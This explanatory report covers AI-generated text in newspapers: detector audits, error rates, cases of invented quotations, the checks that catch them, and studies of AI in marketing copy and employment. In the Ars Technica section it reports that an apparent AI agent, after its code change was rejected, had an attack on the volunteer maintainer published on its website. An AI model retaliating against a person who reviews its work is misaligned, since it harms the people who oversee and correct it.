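In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the three national newspapers as containing AI text, more than six times the 0.7% for news. Over the previous three years, the flagged share of opinion pieces had risen from 0.1% to 3.4%. Most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing.

Guest writers account for most of this. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the papers' regular columnists stayed below 0.5%. Guests usually write where editors can't see them, perhaps with a press office's help, and submit a finished text.

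A year later, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reported on 310 guest columns from the same three papers over one month. Pangram classified ten of them as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, or 16% in all. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.6%, because Semafor left out staff columnists, who rarely use AI, and used a later version of the detector. Still, AI use among guest columnists has probably risen.

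### Do the articles mention AI?

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any mention of AI. In 193 of them (96.5%), the author did not mention it. They also checked the newspapers' websites and found that 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under certain conditions, and two prohibited it but had still published a flagged article.

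The sample included one article from each newspaper, so the result is more representative of newspapers than of articles. A chain that labels hundreds of AI weather reports could add only a few of them to the sample. Some of the 200 articles were mixed and may have involved only a heavy-handed grammar tool, which few newsrooms would think worth mentioning. None of the ten heavy users mentioned AI in their articles either.

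### False claims in AI-generated articles

Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They looked for invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human-written.

Because the samples are small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 51% for the AI-generated articles and from 2% to 11% for the human-written ones. Even at 32% and 11%, the AI-generated articles would have about three times the error rate, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

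Other differences between the two groups might explain part of the eightfold gap, since Russell and colleagues didn't match them by newspaper or topic. AI-generated articles come disproportionately from certain small papers, which may have fewer editors and so publish more mistakes whoever does the writing. These articles also more often cover science and health, where mistakes are easy to make. Such differences could hardly produce the whole gap, but they could make the tool look worse than it is.

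Russell and colleagues don't mention hiding the labels from the people who did the checking, and people who expect mistakes look harder for them. They also didn't check any mixed articles, which make up 43% of the flagged total and may have a lower error rate because a reporter wrote at least part of the text. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells more detectors if people worry about AI text, although anyone can repeat the check from the published links.

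If these rates held for the whole audit, about 4,000 AI-generated articles would contain a false claim, compared with about 8,500 human-written ones, because there were 17 times as many human-written articles. AI-generated articles were much less reliable individually, but human-written ones were still the main source of errors in these newspapers.

Some of the errors are typical of language models. An article in the *LA Sentinel* referred to "former President Trump" in 2025, which suggests it was written by a model whose training text ended before he returned to office. The article also put the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, at 52%, when the real figure is 19%. The Medicaid claim reads like something a person said at an event, so the mistake may have been the speaker's.

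Other errors would have taken minutes to catch. *The Advocate-Messenger* ran an article about its own history that said it printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week. In the *Suncoast News*, most of the quotations in a report on a county board meeting were close to what the speakers had said but didn't match the wording of the public transcript.

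## Why do AI errors get past editors?

AI errors get past editors mainly because nobody compares the text with its source. Editors read a draft for sense and style, and normally trust that the reporter heard or read the words inside the quotation marks. But a language model can invent quotations that pass such a reading, and an honest reporter can submit them without knowing they are false. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 show different ways this happens, and in each, one specific check could have exposed the mistake.

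### Ars Technica: a paraphrase in the reporter's notes

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of charting software. He had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, and an attack on him then appeared on the agent's website. The article quoted Shambaugh's blog about the incident. One of the quotations was a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", but that sentence isn't in the blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

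Senior AI reporter Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, later explained the error in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. He was in bed with Covid and a fever, and wanted exact passages from Shambaugh's post for his outline. He tried to extract them with an experimental tool, but its content policy blocked the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He put the paraphrase in his notes and never checked it against the blog.

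Shambaugh wrote on his blog that he had never spoken to Ars Technica or written the words. The site took the article down the same day, according to 404 Media. TheWrap dates the removal to Sunday, but that is when the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, posted an apology in the article's place. The site later dismissed Edwards.

Once the paraphrase was in Edwards's notes, it looked the same as text he had copied from Shambaugh's blog post. An AI detector would have been little help, because Edwards and his co-author wrote the article themselves. But the post was public, so anyone at Ars Technica could have searched it for each quotation in under a minute.

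The *New York Times* made a similar mistake that spring. A reporter used an AI tool that presented a summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation. In the false quotation, he told politicians who had switched parties to resign that night and stand for re-election. In the speech that the paper quoted in its correction, he said only that voters should be able to petition to remove them. The correction came more than two weeks after publication, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes (Tobitt, 2026). TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that the *Times* treats its published articles as a "red line" that AI may not write. That rule didn't prevent this error, which came in during the research.

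### Mediahuis: fifteen newsletter posts

Peter Vandermeersch ran the Irish division of the European newspaper group Mediahuis until October 2025. He then became the group's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and started a newsletter, in which he often wrote about the need for high standards in the age of AI. In *I am admitting my mistake* (Vandermeersch, 2026), he explains that he had ChatGPT and similar tools summarise long reports, and wrote his posts from the summaries. He used what he calls "irresistible quotes" from those summaries without checking them.

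Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, looked for the quotations in the publications that Vandermeersch had cited and asked the people quoted whether they had said them. He published his findings in *NRC*, a Mediahuis newspaper that Vandermeersch used to edit. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that dozens of quotations were false and that seven people confirmed they had never made the statements. The false quotations appeared in 15 of 53 pieces. These were newsletter posts, some of which the *Sunday Independent* and *Belfast Telegraph* reprinted, although Desmarais describes them as articles for two Mediahuis websites.

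Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor whom he misquoted, rejects this explanation in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). She searched for anything she might have said about "immersive" journalism and found nothing, so there was nothing to paraphrase. Van den Bos also couldn't find the source of quotations attributed to seven other people in the same post. Paraphrasing them would still have misrepresented what each person thought.

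Nobody edited the newsletter, so only Vandermeersch could have checked it before publication. The two newspapers had a second chance to catch the errors, but their editors may have been reluctant to question his work. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) points out that they had reported to him only months earlier. He had also found false quotations in two posts late in 2025, and neither corrected them nor, it seems, told the newspapers. Mediahuis, which already had rules requiring exact quotations and prompt corrections, suspended him as a fellow in March 2026. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said the incident should "never have happened" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist over AI-generated quotes in newsletter*).

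### A freelancer whose quotations sounded right

In September 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, asked freelancers for story ideas about private health care. A writer using the name Victoria Goldiee pitched one that already included interviews, and the magazine decided to commission it. When Hune-Brown looked more closely, he found that a doctor quoted in the pitch had never heard of her and that none of the Canadian magazines she listed had published her. The pitch's formulaic phrasing also suggested that a language model had written it.

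Hune-Brown contacted people quoted in her earlier articles. Several of the ten leading designers and architects quoted in a piece in the design magazine *Dwell* told him they had never spoken to her. Elaine Sutherland, a law professor quoted in the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland*, also said she had never spoken to the writer, but added that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotations raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected from those people.

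Editors miss invented quotations partly because a language model writes likely words, so it tends to give a well-known person a likely opinion. An editor who asks only "would she say that?" is using the test that an invented quotation is most likely to pass. Emailing Sutherland would have settled the matter. The fee was another warning sign. *Dwell* pays from 50 cents a word, so a 1,000-word article would earn $500 at the lowest rate, while ten interviews could easily take ten hours before any writing.

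Nobody has proved that Goldiee used AI. She was publishing before ChatGPT existed, and at least one of her interviews was real. She hung up when Hune-Brown asked about the professor. But editors have the same problem whether she used a chatbot or made things up herself, because they see only the finished text, not how a freelancer produced it.

Editors often trust writers because of their previous publications, so one mistake can lead to others. The magazine *Policy Options* published an apparently invented Canadian writer, Daniel Robson, partly because other outlets had already done so. Its editor, Les Perreaux, told Tobitt that this was "a form of trust cascade". Newspapers can trust suppliers in the same way. In 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI for the syndication company King Features,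 and the newspaper inserted it without editorial review.

### Reporters who checked and still missed the mistake

McClatchy, which owns the *Sacramento Bee*, requires reporters to review the versions of their articles that its Content Scaling Agent produces. In April 2026 the tool rewrote a *Bee* article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned, and merged the accounts of different women in one sentence. The reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

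McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool doesn't add, change or invent facts, but a summary can be false even if every detail in it comes from the original article. For example, if one tenant says a landlord kept her deposit and another says he changed the locks, a summary might say that one tenant lost her deposit and found the locks changed. A reporter who only checks that each detail is in the original will miss this error. The reporter also has to check who said or experienced each thing, which is especially hard with four anonymous witnesses.

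The newspaper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor had only found an attribution unclear. CJR's account is more convincing, because leaving readers unsure which woman is speaking is a serious fault in a story like this.

*The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried using AI for an apparently safer task, writing "cheats", which are summaries of news stories in about 150 words. The site's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* names summarising as the first promising use of AI. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails.

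### Why careful editing isn't enough

An editor can work hard on a text without checking its facts. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, describes how his own book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that didn't hold up. An invented quotation looks like a real one, so editors don't notice it the way they notice a clumsy sentence. According to the journalist Caroline Williams, who has seen the original draft, editors at *Science* put a badly written article through several rounds of improvements. They didn't discover until three months after publication that the author was an impostor using her name.

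Rare errors are also easy to miss. If one AI summary in 50 contains a mistake and a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer spends more than four hours checking for each mistake found, and has good reason to expect the next summary to be fine. Amazon's reviewers, who judged advertisements that were nearly all acceptable, probably caught only about 40% of the bad ones. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may have played a part in these cases, though tiredness and haste would also explain them.

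Programmers who review each other's code have a similar problem. In the blog post *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that reviewers can't reliably find faults they aren't looking for and that they lose concentration after about 400 lines. The post isn't a study of editors, but its argument fits the *Bee*'s case, in which the reporters knew the material well and may have read what they expected to see.

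A thorough check can also take almost as long as writing the text. In 2025, the journalist Hilke Schellmann and colleagues tested AI summaries of local government meetings for CJR. Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* reports that summaries of about 200 words contained almost no hallucinations, but those of around 500 words left out roughly half the facts. Models have improved since, but finding an omission still takes as long, because the reviewer has to read the whole transcript. A two-hour meeting produces about 18,000 words, which take 75 minutes to read. The reviewer could then write the summary in another 15 minutes. An employer that adopts the tool to save time is unlikely to pay to have every summary checked this way.

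### What the list of scandals can and can't tell us

Tobitt's list had 33 entries in mid-October 2026. The table sorts them by how the AI material got in, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| How it got in | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists or editors used AI themselves | 11 | Denmark's *Berlingske* published invented quotations and experts |
| Writers gave a false identity or invented their work | 8 | *Science* published the false Caroline Williams |
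| Real contributors or suppliers used AI | 6 | The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed the reading list |
| Publishers ran AI articles in bulk or under invented names | 5 | Brown Brothers Media used fake bylines across its sites |
| Fake experts or pictures fooled journalists | 3 | British newspapers ran an AI image of Thai police in drag |

About half of the entries involved material from outside the newsroom, so rules for staff would not have prevented those errors. Summaries can also go wrong when the tool lacks the source text. At *Berlingske*, a journalist used a tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool hadn't received that article and produced quotations anyway.

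The list can't show how often AI causes errors, because it includes only mistakes that somebody discovered and made public. *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI* (van den Broeck, 2026) reports that the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* quietly parted with a journalist over "dozens" of articles involving unauthorised AI use and deleted the articles from its site. Other newspapers may have done the same without anyone finding out. The list has no entries from 2024, although that August a Wyoming newspaper, the *Cody Enterprise*, apologised for a new reporter's AI-invented quotations (Fortune, 2024).

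To calculate an error rate, one would also need to know how many articles journalists produced with AI and got right. Use of AI grew quickly, and so did the number of people looking for mistakes, so the error rate could have risen, held steady or fallen while entries rose from 10 in 2025 to 21 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. One entry covers a single Facebook post, while another covers almost 100 articles that an Iranian operation placed in various outlets. Some entries aren't factual errors, such as a *Financial Times* column whose author broke the newspaper's rules by using AI to shorten it.

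Two of the cases do provide an error rate, because someone checked every text in a set. CNET corrected 41 of the 77 stories in its early AI experiment, though many of the faults were minor. Van den Bos found false quotations in 28% of Vandermeersch's posts. Neither rate applies to journalism in general, because CNET used a much older tool and Vandermeersch was unusually careless.

### Human reporters invent quotations too

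Stephen Glass and Jayson Blair, two American reporters, became notorious for inventing material long before ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to blame AI for every false quotation or to compare it with a perfect human reporter. But Russell and colleagues found false claims in 41% of the newspaper articles that their detector attributed to AI, compared with 5% of those it attributed to people.

With AI, an honest reporter can publish an invented quotation by accident. A reporter without AI can misremember or mishear a remark, but has to lie to publish a whole quotation that nobody said. Editors could therefore protect themselves fairly well by hiring honest people and watching for the rare liar. Edwards, by his own account, meant to copy Shambaugh's exact words, and his record would have given an editor no warning. AI also makes deliberate fraud easier, because it can invent the material that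 Glass had to make up himself.

The objection is right about the remedy, because comparing quotations with their sources catches an invented quotation whether a person or an AI invented it. Doing so would have exposed Glass's inventions as well as ChatGPT's. Newsrooms that had always made this comparison would have needed few new checks for AI. Chris Bacon, the editor of the *Cody Enterprise*, took this view and wrote that catching the false quotations had been his job.

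### Checks that would have caught these errors

Each mistake needed a specific check, and some common precautions would have missed it.

| Case | Check that would have caught it | Precaution that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Searching the blog post for each quotation | Running an AI detector on the article |
| *New York Times* | Comparing the quotation with the speech | Banning AI from writing articles |
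| Vandermeersch | Finding each quotation in the report he cited | Turning the quotations into paraphrases |
| *Dwell* and the law journal | Contacting the people quoted | Asking whether the quotations sounded right |
| *Science* | Contacting the real Williams through her own website | Asking sources whether they had been in touch with "Williams" |
| *Sacramento Bee* | Matching each statement to the woman who made it | Checking that each detail was in the original |

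Comparing every quotation with the recording or document is the most useful of these checks. Checking six quotations from a recorded interview might take 12 minutes, at two minutes each. The checker should listen to the recording rather than read the transcript, because AI often produces the transcript too. Checking is faster if the reporter gives a link or a time in the recording for each quotation. Having to provide a link would also have forced Edwards to return to the blog post.

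Newsrooms can also mark AI text so that nobody mistakes it for source material. The *New York Times* analyses large sets of documents with a tool called Cheatsheet, which labels columns of AI-generated text to remind reporters to verify them, according to IRE (2025), the American association of investigative reporters. The label doesn't help if a reporter copies the text into a notebook without it. Ars Technica has a stricter rule, under which reporters may no longer use AI to extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. That rule would have covered Edwards's mistake, but he had also broken the previous policy unintentionally.

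Freelancers' work needs different checks. At a 2026 workshop described in Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026*, Schellmann and Loreben Tuquero recommended calling sources back, checking quotations against documents and using AI detection, among other measures. A call may not establish whether an interview took place. One person quoted in *Dwell* wasn't sure whether she had spoken to Goldiee, but was happy with the quotation anyway. Asking the writer for the recording would avoid this problem. *Wired* normally fact-checks first-time contributors and has a senior editor read their work, but it did neither properly for an article by "Margaux Blanchard", which it later judged an AI fabrication.

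*Wired* became suspicious because of Blanchard's unusual payment request, and the *Mississippi Free Press* caught another false author when the name on an invoice didn't match. Both publications had already run the articles. They could have asked for the same payment details when they accepted the pitch.

None of this would have exposed the first-person essay about music in England that Goldiee sold to *The Guardian*, since it quoted nobody. The editor would have had to check the writer instead. An editor at the Canadian site The Tyee (2026) asks for a video call when a freelancer seems suspicious. Goldiee agreed to a video call with Hune-Brown, but switched to audio ten minutes beforehand and cheerfully answered his questions for several minutes. The *Ottawa Citizen*, which also published Robson, now requires new opinion writers to live in Ottawa or visit often, meet a journalist in person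 and pose for a photograph. These rules should stop most impostors, but they also exclude unknown writers who live too far away to visit.

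## Do experiments show that AI makes marketing writing faster or better?

In experiments, AI makes short marketing texts faster to write, and graders usually rate the results at least as highly as human work. Customers' behaviour changes much less. When one research team ran its test advertisements on X, those made by a person with an AI agent drew about as many clicks as those made by two people. Companies seem to gain more when they have AI write dozens of versions and keep the one customers click on most.

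### Writing with ChatGPT in early 2023

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a well-known experiment within three months of ChatGPT's release. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each person did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it on the second. The rest signed up for unrelated software. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group the writers were in.

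On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less and got grades 18% higher. People with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points, while those who had already done well kept their grades and finished faster.

Few participants changed ChatGPT's text much. A third submitted its first answer as is. Another 53% edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and those who edited longer didn't get better grades. ChatGPT users also scored no higher than the raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang included among the graded texts. The 18% improvement therefore mostly reflects how GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, compared with a professional on a generic task.

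The time saving depended heavily on the choice of task. Noy and Zhang deliberately avoided tasks that required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. A copywriter who spent 11 minutes confirming a boot's specifications would lose the whole gain. Noy told MIT News that the speed benefits would be smaller in real work, because people have to check facts and write prompts. Still, two months after the experiment, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used the tool at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others.

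A larger experiment with a stronger model, GPT-4, found similar results for writing but worse results on another kind of task. *Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026) summarises this study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 creative and analytical tasks, including persuasive writing, consultants with AI worked 25% faster and their work scored over 40% higher. On a business case that required combining interviews with a spreadsheet, those with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Today's models might well solve that case, but a good brief often depends on similar reading across a client's material, and a polished wrong answer is hard to spot.

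### A person or an AI agent as teammate

Copywriters often work with a partner, so the effect of AI on teams matters too. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, asked 2,234 Americans to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in October 2024. They randomly paired each participant with another person or with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners could chat and edit the same advertisement on a shared screen. The agent could write copy, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only people could submit the finished advertisement. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could.

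People working with an AI agent submitted 50% more advertisements per worker than people working with a human partner. The 1,258 people with agents made 7,266 advertisements, or 5.8 each, while the 976 people with human partners made 3,758, or 3.9 each and 7.6 per pair. An employer who replaced one member of each pair with an agent would get about a quarter fewer advertisements from half the staff.

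Even that may overstate the agent's effect. In the human pairs, both partners had to confirm each submission, which takes time. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they had no group of people working alone, so some of the 50% may come from not having a human partner rather than from AI.

Ju and Aral then had 1,168 other Americans rate the advertisements on seven-point scales. Compared with ads from teams of two people, those from human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 lower for pictures, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either. Ju and Aral suggest that two people could argue about a picture until both liked it, while GPT-4o was a poor judge of what catches the eye. Image tools have improved since, so human-AI teams may no longer make worse pictures.

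The field test ran on X in January and February 2025 and used 2,000 of the advertisements. X showed them 4.9 million times, and people clicked 7,546 times, or about 15 clicks for every 10,000 showings. Ju and Aral found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or how long people then looked at the report. They estimate that advertisements from human-AI teams had about 1% lower odds of a click, with a margin of error from roughly 6% lower to 4% higher, so a large advantage for either kind of team is unlikely.

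Ju and Aral argue that the agent produced a real gain despite this null result. The human-AI teams wrote better-rated text, and advertisements with better-rated text got more clicks, so the agent should have raised clicks by improving the text. They calculate a gain of about 1%, or some 15 extra clicks per million showings. That estimate rests on a correlation, because the experiment did not assign text quality at random. Better writers may also have chosen more interesting findings from the report to advertise.

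### Does the AI's manner matter?

In the same experiment, Ju and Aral instructed each agent to show high or low levels of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on the same traits. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) separately examined the 1,258 people who worked with agents to see which combinations of human and agent traits produced better advertisements.

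The three largest effects of pairing people and AI agents by personality were all harmful. Ratings fell most, by about 0.4 standard deviations or roughly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, when extraverted people worked with conscientious agents. Conscientious people did worse with agreeable agents, and neurotic people did worse with conscientious ones. Some pairings helped; for example, conscientious people produced better text and pictures with conscientious agents.

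A possible reason is that teams do worse when the AI simply complies. In the chat logs from each of the three bad matches, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent with a low level of the same trait.

The link between personality and customers' responses is indirect. Among the 1,152 human-AI advertisements that ran on X, text that was one standard deviation better was associated with a 7% higher click rate, and pictures that were one standard deviation better with a 3.9% lower cost per click. These results make it reasonable for an agency to try several sets of instructions for its writing tool. Giving staff a personality test first would be premature, because the evidence comes from members of the public who spent 40 minutes with an older model.

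### Ghostwriter or critic

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) compared two ways of using AI to write advertisements. Experts and non-experts wrote an advertisement either without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that drafted the text, or with the model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on the person's own text. The researchers then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks.

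The model improved non-experts' advertisements when they used it as a critic, bringing them close to the experts' in both content and results. It gave no significant benefit as a ghostwriter, and experts did worse when they used it that way.

Chen and Chan attribute the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. A copywriter selling hiking boots who starts with a model's draft about conquering the mountain is likely to just improve the sentences about the mountain. Starting from an empty page, an expert might notice that customers' reviews are mostly about wet feet and build the advertisement on that. A model used as a critic gives feedback after the writer has chosen an idea, so it can point out a weak opening or a missing price without supplying the idea. Anchoring harms non-experts less, and feedback also helps them see what is wrong with a draft.

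These results seem to conflict with Noy and Zhang's, whose weaker writers gained a great deal by handing in ChatGPT's text. Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies measured. Graders reward a press release for being clear and complete, which a model can easily achieve, but a social media advertisement with the same qualities can still get no clicks. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people who left more of the writing to the agent submitted fewer advertisements but got higher ratings for their text, which fits the pattern for graders.

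The ghostwriter arrangement, which lowered experts' results, is common in practice. Clients send copywriters AI drafts to polish at a discount. Newer models write better drafts, which may have reduced the harm. But a better draft could also anchor a writer more firmly, because the writer finds less to object to.

### Newer tests on real customers

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way Meta uses AI drafts that doesn't require any single draft to be good. Most of the researchers work at Meta.

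1. A language model takes an advertisement written by a person and writes five new versions.
2. A second, smaller model ranks the five. The team trained it on the advertiser's past experiments, so it has learned which wording did better with that company's customers.
3. The language model sees the ranking and writes five more versions, trying to beat the best.
4. The smaller model ranks all ten, and the winner goes to a person for review.

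The team repeats this many times, then shows the surviving versions to customers, gradually showing the more successful ones more often. The main test compared 40 AI-refined advertisements with ten written by people. The best AI-refined advertisement got 45.1% more engagement (such as clicks) than the best human one, and the six most successful advertisements were all AI-refined. Two further tests found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%.

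Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. If the AI and human advertisements among the 50 in the main test had been equally good on average, the best would still have been an AI version four times out of five, and AI versions would have filled all of the top six places about one time in four. So the test can't show that the model writes better than people. This hardly matters to an advertiser, because extra versions cost so little.

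Testing with customers was essential, though. The advertisement that the ranking model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, so a company that published it without a test would have chosen one of the worst.

Results from online retail are more modest. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised tests at a large international shopping platform. Two of the researchers consulted for the company and a third worked there. Three of the tests, from December 2023 and January 2024, involved marketing copy.

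| AI-written text | Comparison | Tested on | Sales | Share who bought | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | 4.8 million shoppers | +2.1% | +1.3% | −3.9% |
| Push messages to phones | Standard messages by staff | 13.7 million shoppers | +1.6%* | +3.0% | −11.4% |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5%* | −2.3%* | – |

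An asterisk marks a change small enough to be due to chance. For the titles, "share who bought" means the share of products that sold at least once.

The AI product descriptions helped partly because nearly half of the products previously had little or no text. Shoppers in the AI group saw the AI description above any existing human one, so the result shows that some text is better than none, or more text better than less, but not whether AI would beat a copywriter. In the push message experiment, only about 40% of the AI group received an AI message, so the true effect may be larger than the table shows. The Google titles did badly, and Fang and colleagues think this was because the model left out keywords that shoppers search for.

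Amazon got better results with search advertisements after adjusting the model to the search engine's preferred style. In a live test on 10,000 search terms, Liu and colleagues found that AI copy got more total clicks than template copy, at a lower cost per click, while the share of viewers who clicked was about the same.

Smaller studies outside real markets have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat human ones in two online experiments where readers could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The human writers were people with a background in behavioural science in one experiment and ordinary Americans in the other, rather than professional fundraisers. In research on slogans described in the University of Minnesota's *AI-generated ad slogans may rival those made by experts*, professionals tended to connect better with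 consumers, though AI could match them with certain strategies.

### Does AI-assisted copy sound the same?

Most experiments that measured speed or quality found that AI makes marketing writing faster or better. Ju and Aral converted each advertisement's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far it was from the average for its group. The human-AI advertisements were more similar to one another, and people who delegated more writing to the AI agent produced text closer to the average.

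*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found the same thing outside the laboratory. It used difference-in-differences to compare countries where the platform offered an AI writing tool with countries where it didn't. The tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of its earlier level of 0.24, but the petitions did not become more successful.

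One reason AI marketing copy can sound alike is that language models favour likely words, so two companies that ask for an email about hiking boots will get similar emails. Kalman and Wan add that when a tool offers more drafts than anyone has time to read, people take the first plausible one or reuse a prompt that worked before. Thirty drafts can lead to less variety than three, because nobody looks at the unusual ones.

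AI doesn't always make marketing copy more alike. At the retailer Fang studied, staff had been writing a few dozen push messages a month, and AI produced nearly 2.7 million different ones, though many presumably differed only in the product and a few words. People who gave Ju and Aral's agent clear instructions about the task, and chatted less, made better advertisements that were no more alike than usual. This is a correlation, so these people may simply have had more ideas. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) also found that adapting the AI to each user countered its tendency to produce similar campaigns.

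The danger for marketers comes mainly from companies all making the same choice. A company can sensibly choose the typical email if it gets the most clicks this week, and so can each of its rivals. But if they all do, a customer may not remember which one sold the boots. A test that compares two versions of one company's email can't detect this, because both groups of customers get the same emails from its rivals.

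### What clicks measure, and what they miss

The click rate is the share of showings that lead to a click. Because it measures real behaviour, it is a better guide than asking people whether they like an advertisement. But on X more than 99.8% of the showings led to no click, and the click rate can't distinguish people who ignored the advertisement from people who disliked it or remembered the name.

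Platforms also choose who sees each advertisement. If X's software shows one version to people who click a lot and another to people who don't, the difference in clicks is weak evidence about the wording. Ju and Aral tried to limit this problem by giving each campaign its own postcodes and adjusting for the money spent, but advertisers comparing results usually do neither.

Clicks don't guarantee purchases either, as Mercari found with its subject lines, and purchases can mislead if the copy promised too much. Fang and colleagues therefore checked product returns for a year and customers' ratings, and found that neither got worse. That is reassuring about exaggeration, but some disappointed customers keep a cheap item and just don't shop there again, which tests lasting between a day and two weeks can't measure.

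Reputation is even harder to measure, and there are signs that AI could damage it. In one experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose AI-written advertisements about as often as human ones, by 51% to 49%. In another, the AI advertisements did better, but recognising one as AI-written reduced its appeal by 21 percentage points. A Gartner survey of June 2026, cited in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), found that 49% of American consumers thought generative AI had made content worse. Judging by its title, that paper nonetheless found that AI-written posts get more engagement, though accounts that use AI may differ from others in other respects.

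Noy and Zhang anticipated part of this problem in 2023. They suggested that carefully written messages used to show that a company had spent time and thought on its customers, and that customers might value such messages less once they no longer showed this. To test the idea, a company would have to send AI copy to one random group of customers and human copy to another for a year or more, then compare how many in each group were still buying.

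## What happens to staff, and their pay, when employers adopt AI?

Most writers in the experiments used AI for less than an hour, so the results can't show whether working faster leads to better pay or helps someone keep their job. Two large studies cover longer periods. Danish staff who used chatbots saw no measurable change in pay or hours in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, payroll records to June 2026 show that employment of people in their early twenties has fallen well behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, though economists dispute how much of this AI caused.

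### Survey answers matched to pay records

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to official records of their monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. In late 2024, they invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The respondents worked in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including journalism and marketing. The official records cover employees, so they contain little information about freelance work.

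Nearly four in five of those invited didn't complete the survey, and people who like AI may have been more willing to answer. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate from 20% to 23%, and answers about AI were much the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the response rate rose so little.

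The study is stronger on marketing than on journalism. Only 325 respondents were registered as journalists, compared with almost 1,800 marketing professionals. But the marketing group includes many people who don't write copy for a living.

### What employers did about chatbots

About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and 6% said it forbade them. Most of the others had no policy at work or didn't know of one. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 61% of workers had an enterprise chatbot (one the employer buys or builds for its staff) and 39% had training.

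| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
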